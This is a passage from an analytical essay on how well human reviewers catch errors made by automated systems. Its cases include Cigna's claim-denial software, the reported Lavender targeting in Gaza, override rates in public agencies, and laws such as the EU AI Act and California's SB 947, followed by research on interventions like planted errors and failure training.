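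Cigna also says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials in two months. If those denials were 6% of the claims checked, the software checked about five million claims in that time, which is possible for a company whose plans cover 18 million people. But no doctor needs to see the 94% that are paid automatically, and the figure doesn't show how carefully doctors examined the other 6%, which the review requirement is meant to protect.

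Cigna's own estimates suggest why it was unlikely to review these claims more closely. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual way of denying a claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor review it, can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and expected this to produce about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Even at $200 each, the usual reviews would have cost about $3.6 million, so the denials would have saved money only if the reviews were much cheaper. Cigna says that the savings go to its clients and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, but thorough reviews would have cost more than the denials saved, whoever received the savings.

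Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits but let two others proceed, one for breach of Cigna's duty to plan members and one under California's unfair competition law. Three of the six named plaintiffs could not pursue those two claims because, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a Cigna medical officer had declared that PxDx never processed their insurance claims, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. According to Courthouse News, a judge at this stage decides only whether a legal claim is plausible.

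Another plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Both sides then asked for a new timetable, under which the plaintiffs would apply on 29 October 2026 to represent other patients as a class. That request, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), also mentions a similar lawsuit in Connecticut and nearly 2.1 million pages of documents that Cigna has handed over. The documents may show what the doctors saw and for how long, but the California court has not yet ruled on either question.

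### Lavender and the 20-second check

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision about whom to bomb. The main source is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, based on accounts from six unnamed officers who had used AI to find targets during the war.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members and identified people who resembled them, for example in whom they communicated with. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets contained 37,000 people.

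About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% had a link to Hamas. The army then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. For suspected junior members, officers had to confirm only that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was presumably a mistake. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

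The 20-second figure comes from B. alone, although the article reports that other officers also described the check as minimal. None of the officers gave an override rate. But the check could not have caught a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked, however carefully an officer did it, because any man would pass. This was true of the most common error B. described, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man.

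If the 90% accuracy rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The error rate may have been higher, because B. said officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and people with lower scores are less likely to be militants. The article doesn't give the number of people on the list whom the army attacked, so the 3,700 can't be used as an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake.

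Even a perfect identity check would not have saved the families of men whom Lavender had marked correctly. The officers said that the army preferred to bomb suspects at home, usually at night, and for a time accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The Palestinian Health Ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks of the war, but this total covers all Israeli attacks, and nobody has established how many involved Lavender.

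The army rejects this account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

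Part of this reply can be true even if the officers are right, because a directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure don't carry out. But the two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender scored people. An article in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports on harm involving AI, quotes an earlier statement in which the army acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The quotation doesn't specify whether those tools selected people or only buildings, which the army marked with a separate system called the Gospel.

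Outsiders can't settle the dispute. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts (Meyer, 2024, *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*). RUSI, a British defence research institute, says in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza depend on faulty data and rough approximations. That finding makes careful review more necessary, but it doesn't show how long officers spent on each name.

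The officers also disagree on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only for the first week or two of the war, which would mean it ended around the time the army approved the list. Another said the army began to target everyone on the list a few weeks later. The six accounts agree well enough to make it credible that the checks were minimal, but they do not show how long this lasted or how many people it affected.

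### How often officials change a score

Some public authorities have disclosed how often their staff depart from automated scores. Spanish police departed from VioGén's domestic violence ratings in about 5% of cases. The Polish digital-rights foundation Panoptykon reported that employment advisers changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the support categories that an algorithm had assigned to job seekers. In Catalonia, prison staff use a system called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the system in about 3% of cases.

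An override rate alone proves little about diligence, but it does limit how many errors staff can have corrected. Even if every override was justified,

hit rate ≤ override rate / error rate

No reliable error rate is available for these three systems, so the table shows the limit for two assumed rates.

| | Outputs that staff changed | Most errors they could have caught if 10% were wrong | Most errors they could have caught if 20% were wrong |
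|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job-seeker categories | under 1% | under 10% | under 5% |
| RisCanvi | about 3% | about 30% | about 15% |
| VioGén | about 5% | about 50% | about 25% |

If the Polish algorithm was wrong at least one time in ten, advisers missed more than nine out of ten of its errors. They could have caught most of its errors only if it was wrong less than 2% of the time, which seems unlikely for an algorithm based on a short questionnaire about people's work and circumstances.

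The number of formal overrides may understate the staff's influence. Polish advisers and Catalan prison staff entered much of the information themselves, so someone who disagreed with a likely result could answer a question differently and get another score. The official record would then show agreement. Investigators would have to compare the answers with the underlying files to find out how often this happened.

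Panoptykon gave three reasons why Polish advisers seldom changed a category: pressure from superiors, little time to think about it, and a tendency to regard the computer's answer as objective. Only the last is automation bias. An adviser who doubted the algorithm but was short of time, or whose manager discouraged changes, would also have seldom changed a category.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials overrode their system much more often. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. A hotline worker then decides whether to recommend an investigation. Workers disagreed with about a third of the scores, according to Carnegie Mellon University research that the Associated Press cited in 2022.

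In their 2020 paper *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so a high override rate did not mean that they ignored it. The researchers could also check whether workers responded to errors, because a technical fault had caused the tool to display wrong scores for some families. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval, so they could to some extent tell good scores from bad ones.

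The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated. Their findings therefore show that workers noticed many faulty calculations, but not whether workers were right about which children were in danger.

Several differences might explain why these workers resisted the tool when others did not. They had heard the caller's account, which the score did not include, and could look up the family's history. Cigna's doctors reportedly saw only what was on the claim, and the Israeli officers did not have to look at the intelligence. The hotline workers also had to decide for themselves, with the score as one piece of evidence, whereas the doctors received claims the software had already marked for denial. The study covered only one county, so it can't show which difference mattered most.

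### Inattention or no time to look

A reviewer can miss an error because her attention lapses or because her job gives her too little chance to find it. To tell which, we can ask whether a fully alert person could have caught the error with the same information and time. An attentive safety driver could have prevented the Tempe crash, so that was a lapse of attention. At Cigna, even fully alert reviewers would probably have missed errors with the information and time they had.

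According to ProPublica, one Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each, and nobody can open and read a patient's file in that time. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim, she spent only about 40 hours on them, or an hour a day. She therefore seems to have had time to spare, but using all of it would still not have allowed a proper review.

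Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors. Three doctors accounted for most of the denials, if ProPublica's figures for individual doctors cover the same two months as its total. Muney acknowledged that Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors to review every denial manually. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, but ProPublica describes no comparable measure of how many wrong denials they had caught.

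In the Israeli case, an officer who checked dozens of targets a day could have spent much longer than 20 seconds on each, since 60 checks at that speed take only 20 minutes. The checks were short because of the number of targets the army wanted. B. said superiors shouted at his unit to bring them more. Checking the whole list at 20 seconds a name would take about 206 hours. At one hour a name, it would take 37,000 hours, or more than six weeks for 100 officers working eight hours every day.

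One officer defended the short check by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every junior suspect, so the army has to accept a margin of error. On this view, the army had measured Lavender's error rate and chosen to tolerate it, so the short checks did not result from officers failing to pay attention. Whether that choice was lawful or moral is a separate question from whether the officers were vigilant. But if the army did make that choice, the 20-second check did almost nothing to protect the people on the list, and calling it human review of their cases would be misleading.

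Attention and workload can also affect each other. B. said that officers checked more at first and stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. That resembles automation complacency, except that the reduced checking reportedly became the procedure. A manager who sees reviewers approve nearly everything may decide that they need less time, which leaves the next group no opportunity to be more careful.

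More time would not necessarily have been enough. The second Cigna doctor in van Terheyden's case cited the patient's medical records, so someone had apparently looked at them, but the doctor still upheld the denial. A reviewer outside Cigna, who had to decide only whether van Terheyden had needed the test, later overturned it.

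## Who answers for an approved error, and what does the law ask of the reviewer?

When a reviewer approves a wrong output, her signature makes her the easiest person to blame, even if she had ten seconds to decide and never saw the file. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator who had little control over a failure can absorb the blame for it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

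One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean the valve was shut and cut back the emergency water supply. Many accounts blamed human error, although the plant's designers had decided what the light would show.

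Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes a more recent case. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong match by facial recognition software. All three companies that had produced the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work and disciplined two officers, though he had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

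At that error rate, even good detectives would have made many wrong arrests. Suppose a detective rejects 90% of the wrong matches and only 10% of the right ones. Out of 100 matches, she would approve about ten wrong ones and four right ones, so nearly three-quarters of the people she pursued would be innocent. The officers in Detroit may well have been careless, as Green accepts, but the people who chose the software had far more influence on how often wrong arrests would happen.

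Blame doesn't always fall on the reviewer. Patients sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed its denials. Elish's cases show that operators can be blamed for other people's decisions, but not how often this happens. The safety driver in Tempe fits Elish's description only partly. Prosecutors charged her and not Uber, but she could have stopped the car if she had been watching.

### When a promise of review justifies a bad system

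Green's main objection to human oversight is that it makes flawed systems easier to adopt. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", though none defined that word precisely. None of the 41 policies required an agency to test how well people worked with an algorithm before using the algorithm.

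A simple calculation shows how the promise of review can do harm. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of benefit claims, and their office considers replacing them with a system that wrongly refuses 8%. The office promises that reviewers will catch half of the system's errors, which would bring the rate down to 4%. If they catch only a fifth, the rate will be 6.4%, and claimants will be worse off than before. Leaving aside any correct refusals that reviewers overturn, the new arrangement is an improvement only if

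hit rate > 1 − (old error rate / system's error rate)

In this example, reviewers have to catch more than 37.5% of the errors. An office that hasn't measured what share its reviewers catch doesn't know whether the change will help.

Green also criticises courts for relying on discretion. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and can change sentences wrongly if it does. A score can tip a close case without deciding every case, so the court's position isn't quite as contradictory as he suggests. But the court had no good evidence that judges can limit a score's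 influence in this way, and Green cites experiments in which people unknowingly gave more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasised.

His claim that people "are unable" to oversee algorithms is too strong. Hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many faulty scores, as he acknowledges, and participants in Yan's experiment blocked more than half of an AI assistant's unwanted actions. The evidence better supports his more modest conclusion that agencies should presume oversight is ineffective until they show that it works.

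He proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would have to rule out uses that violate basic rights, and show that the algorithm is reliable and that the decision does not depend too much on individual judgement. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would test their oversight first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. An elected body or the public would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has to approve surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would continue to monitor how staff oversee the algorithm.

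This would have exposed the weakness of a 1.2-second review before it affected anyone. But a short laboratory test with frequent errors will probably overestimate how many rare errors staff catch after a year on the job, so the later monitoring matters more than the initial test. Green's proposal also requires evidence for a person working with an algorithm but not for a person working alone, who may make worse decisions. He answers that agencies can reform a bad process in other ways, which is true but doesn't show that they will.

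### Reasons to keep a named person

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be useful in other ways. Suppose a claimant loses his benefits because he missed a deadline while he was in hospital. The system applied the rule correctly, so there is no error for the reviewer to catch, but an official with discretion can waive the deadline. Green notes that people expect officials to respond to individual circumstances, and that many find it dehumanising to have an algorithm judge them. The share of errors a reviewer catches doesn't measure either benefit. But the official needs the authority to make exceptions, and an employer who discourages every departure from the system's output removes this reason for having a reviewer.

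A person can also hear appeals. People who appeal can supply facts missing from the file, and appeals are likely to contain a higher share of errors than the ordinary stream of decisions. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and appeals come from 20% of the people who were wrongly refused and 2% of everyone else. The reviewer then receives 218 appeals, and 20 of them concern a wrong decision. That is about one in 11, compared with one in 100 among all decisions, so she is less exposed to the prevalence effect. But the other 80 wrong decisions never reach her. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to appeal, and that the harm may already have happened by the time they succeed.

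The person who answers for a decision must be able to change it. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after the pandemic cancelled exams. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. The EDPS also warns organisations not to use a human reviewer to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. One way to avoid this is to name both a reviewer who can explain and correct the individual decision and a senior official who answers for the choice of system and the time that reviewers have.

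### Does being held to account improve checking?

Employers sometimes hope that reviewers will be more careful if they have to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to flag a problem or gave wrong advice. The researchers told some of them that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part.

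People who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions overlooked fewer problems that the aid had failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice less often. Making people answer for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not bring the same benefit. This suggests employers should be careful about what they measure. Cigna, for example, used monthly scorecards to hold its doctors accountable for speed.

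The benefit may be smaller for professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots through a similar test in a flight simulator. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance did not reliably reduce their errors. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit because it included so few pilots.

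Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it, and don't know what answer their audience wants. The audience should also be well informed and interested in how people reached the decision, rather than only in how it turned out. People tend to adopt the audience's view when they know it, and to defend a decision they have already made if they have to justify it.

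Many reviewers work under the opposite conditions. A Polish employment adviser whose manager disliked changes to the algorithm's categories knew which answer would please him, so having to explain herself would probably have made her approve more of them. Blaming reviewers only after an accident is a poor incentive, because most missed errors never come to light. If a reviewer misses eight errors in every 1,000 outputs and one missed error in 50 comes to light, she will be blamed about once in 6,250 outputs, and whether that happens in any given month is mostly luck. An employer who regularly asked her to explain a few randomly chosen decisions, including correct ones, would come closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions.

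Accountability may also change how readily a reviewer rejects outputs without improving her ability to spot errors. If she fears blame for wrong approvals, she can protect herself by rejecting more outputs, whether or not they are correct, so her employer should count the correct outputs she rejects as well as the wrong ones she approves.

### Four laws

The main laws on human review differ in how much they require of reviewers, but none explicitly requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

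| Law | State in October 2026 | What the human role must include | Does it require a measured hit rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Adopted, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | The ability to understand, monitor and override the system, with suitable training and authority | No, although oversight must be effective |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | In force | A real influence on the decision | No |
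| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since February 2026 | "Meaningful" involvement in the decision | No |
| California's SB 947 | Signed, starts in July 2027 | Checking the output against supporting information | No, but the employer may have to prove that it complied |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to INNOQ's *Article 14*, a copy of the text with a summary, these people must, among other things, be able to monitor and understand the system, intervene in its operation and override it. The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A company that sells hiring software is a provider, and an employer that uses the software to select applicants is a deployer.

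Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and working conditions, which also affect how much people rely on a system. Only the provider's duties mention automation bias, although according to the paper, courts could interpret the deployer's duties to include it.

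Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection. Planted errors misled the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial despite their AI training. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that a provider can't rely on an on-screen warning alone, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so regulators should examine whether the warning worked. This interpretation is reasonable and would bring the Act closest to requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors, but the Act doesn't say how to measure this.

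Proving a violation would be difficult. A single wrong approval rarely shows that the reviewer relied too much on the machine, since she might have made the same mistake alone. The paper says courts will probably depend on psychologists to examine the conditions of the review, for example by checking how quickly the reviewer made each decision. It describes testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but says European lawmakers or standards bodies are unlikely to demand anything so expensive. Instead, it suggests that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

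The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although there are exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even this rule sets no minimum for how many errors the checkers must catch. If each checker missed 40% of wrong matches and their misses were unrelated, only 16% would get past both. But if the same resemblance fooled both of them, the second check would add little.

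Some systems may escape these duties. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points to an exception for systems in sensitive areas that the provider judges not to pose a significant risk. No regulator has to check that judgement before the system goes on sale. One ground for the exception is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But a tool meant only to support a decision can end up determining it if reviewers defer to the tool.

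None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act also contains a grace period for existing systems, so some may remain outside these rules for longer. The Act still requires developers to design high-risk systems to allow human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which uses the text as amended in July.

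#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

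European data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture", according to guidance that Green quotes, so an organisation can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. The German court had said this happened in almost all cases with a poor score.

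*Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes from this judgment that a decision may count as automated even when an employee has full authority to depart from the score. A company could therefore satisfy the AI Act's rules on training and awareness and still come under Article 22. The EDPS similarly advises organisations, as good practice, to presume that a system is making the decisions where staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. Officers formally made the final decision but often followed the tool's prediction.

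Override rates are more relevant to the SCHUFA test than to measuring diligence, because they can show how far the score determines the outcome. But the test concerns how much influence the score has, not how well the reviewer decides. A bank that reversed one in ten refusals at random would seem less dependent on the score without correcting many errors.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

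#### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things about someone.

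This wording makes it harder to present a click as a human decision, but the Act does not specify how much time, information or skill makes involvement meaningful. Ministers can make regulations on what does or doesn't qualify. The Act also allows solely automated decisions in more situations than before, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People affected by these decisions have a right to be told about them, to contest them and to obtain human intervention. The UK therefore relies more on appeals than it did before, and these help only the people who make them.

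#### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the reviewer can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

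Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he found its restrictions "overly broad". National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that the vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, as well as independent contractors. The new law requires human review only for discipline and dismissal, and only for employees. It also bars employers from using automated systems to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or religion, to break labour or civil rights laws, or to predict and punish the exercise of legal rights.

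The bill is unusually specific about evidence. Its text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lists sources the reviewer may use, such as personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. In a legal dispute over the review, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This would be difficult for an employer without records of the review.

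However, the law doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out, so employers may claim the system was only one factor among several. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation takes eight hours at $65 an hour, it costs $520, so the penalty alone would not persuade an employer to carry one out. The prospect of punitive damages and legal fees in court may be a stronger incentive.

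The reviewer may also check the output against the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker because his faulty scanner recorded too few parcels. A manager who checks the scanner's records will find that they support the recommendation, and can confirm the dismissal without learning that the worker had packed as many parcels as everyone else. She would be more likely to find the error if she counted the parcels or asked him what had happened, but the law leaves that choice to the employer.

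## Which changes to the reviewer's task help people catch more errors?

Employers who have to provide human review can mostly decide how their reviewers work. They can slip test cases into the queue, train reviewers on faulty outputs, make them commit to an answer before they see the machine's, or give them more breaks. A change is worth paying for if it helps reviewers catch more errors, doesn't make them reject many more correct outputs, and keeps working once they are used to it. Researchers have tested the first condition fairly often, the second less often, and the third hardly at all.

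### Planted errors

Many countries require airports to plant fake threats in baggage screening. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately tells her that the threat was not real. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

Planted errors make faults less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect, and they give the reviewer feedback she would otherwise seldom get. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for guns and knives that rarely appeared. Partway through, they inserted a short burst of images, half of which contained a weapon, and told people after each one whether they had been right. People then missed fewer of the rare weapons. The feedback has to be limited to the burst, because Caruso and colleagues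 found that feedback after every ordinary item makes people more reluctant to report a target.

In the most careful recent test, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among 12 letters, where one display in ten contained a T. Some students got a burst of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of them with a T. The others got 50 planted Ts scattered among the 250 ordinary displays. Both groups found more of the ordinary Ts than they did without the extra displays, and neither method was reliably better. Planting targets raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6% in a later experiment with 32 students, which removed about a quarter of the misses, and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another experiment with 81 students.

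The students improved only at finding what the researchers had planted. In one experiment they had to look for both Ts and Os, and when the researchers planted only one kind, the students became no better at finding the other. This may be because they looked first at the letters that resembled the kind planted most often, as eye tracking showed in a similar experiment. Students in that experiment did not inspect more of the display when it might contain a planted target.

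This is a serious limitation for AI review, because AI errors vary far more than Ts and Os do. If a hospital plants invented references in AI-written summaries, its doctors may get better at spotting these but no better at noticing a wrong conclusion drawn from genuine references, and they might even neglect the conclusions. The hospital would need to plant many kinds of error and add new kinds as they turn up in real use.

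Planted errors also add work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. To raise the share of wrong outputs to one in ten, the employer has to add 100 planted ones, which gives the reviewer 10% more to read. Someone has to write the planted errors and make sure that any the reviewer misses never take effect. The errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some of the weapons projected into X-ray images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A reviewer who can recognise planted errors may score well on them and still miss the real ones.

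Planted errors may also make reviewers too suspicious. Take the reviewer with a d′ of 2, for whom a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. At an error rate of 1%, she does best by catching 44 of the 100 errors in 10,000 outputs and rejecting 158 correct outputs. If planted errors lead her to act as if 10% of the outputs were wrong, she will catch about 85 of the real errors but reject about 1,700 correct outputs. She would be better off without the planted errors unless a miss is at least 37 times as bad as a false alarm.

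Whether this happens depends on whether planted errors make her better at telling errors from correct outputs (her sensitivity) or only make her readier to report an error (a looser criterion). Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but their task produced almost none because few people mistake an L for a T. Caruso and colleagues report that the 2007 bursts did loosen people's criterion. They also describe a mammography task in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer.

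Evidence from real workplaces is more limited. According to research that Becker and colleagues cite, screeners at airports that had adopted threat image projection detected more threats than screeners at airports that had not, and they found the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each image. A hospital that already has two readers may therefore gain little from planted cases, though the result doesn't show that they are useless.

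The benefit can outlast the planted errors for a while. After the 2007 bursts, people kept their looser criterion when weapons became rare again. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found that the frequency of disease and the feedback in one set of images affected decisions about the next. These effects lasted from one part of an experiment to another. It is unknown whether a reviewer still benefits after a year of planted errors or has learned to distinguish them from real ones.

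### Letting people experience a failure

People who have seen a system fail may check it more carefully than people who have only heard that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with engineering students supervising a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

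The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly and failed to raise an alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The difference is very large, but the experiment had only 23 usable participants, and the percentages probably represent eight of 10 students and two of 11.

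When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the gap had almost disappeared (22.2% and 18.2%). The other students had apparently learned the same lesson from the first miss. Training with faults therefore mainly protects against the first failure. That protection is more valuable when the failure could kill someone than when it would only cause some rework.

The training did not help students resist wrong advice. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. In earlier work by the same research team, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more often while the aid was silent. As with planted errors, people became more careful about the kind of failure they had experienced. A reviewer who has to catch both wrong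 statements and omissions in AI-written reports should therefore see examples of both in training.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment with 88 students in *Misuse of automation* (2010). The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students accepted it, compared with 20.4% of those who had seen no earlier failure. The first group also looked at more of the readings needed to check each diagnosis (97.4% compared with 92.0%), and this difference lasted throughout the two-hour session.

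The protection against wrong advice may have faded sooner. Some students had worked with the aid for half an hour before the final failure, and others for two hours.

| | Accepted the final wrong diagnosis after 30 minutes | Accepted it after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the shorter sessions. The groups were so small that this pattern could be chance, but it is a reason to doubt that one bad experience protects a reviewer for long.

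Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had called up all the readings they needed to tell that it was wrong. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. An employer who only checked whether reviewers opened the evidence would have counted these students as careful.

Training with faults takes little time, since the students in the 2008 experiment needed only an hour of practice with the aid. Ordinary training is not a substitute. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The experiments on failure are slightly more hopeful, because the right kind of training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

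### Returning the work to people

A supervisor who does the machine's job for a while has to pay attention to that job and gets some practice at it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel while watching for failures in an automated system that controlled the engines. Under one arrangement, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second of three half-hour sessions. Under another, the handover depended on how well the person was performing. Both arrangements improved monitoring of the automated system.

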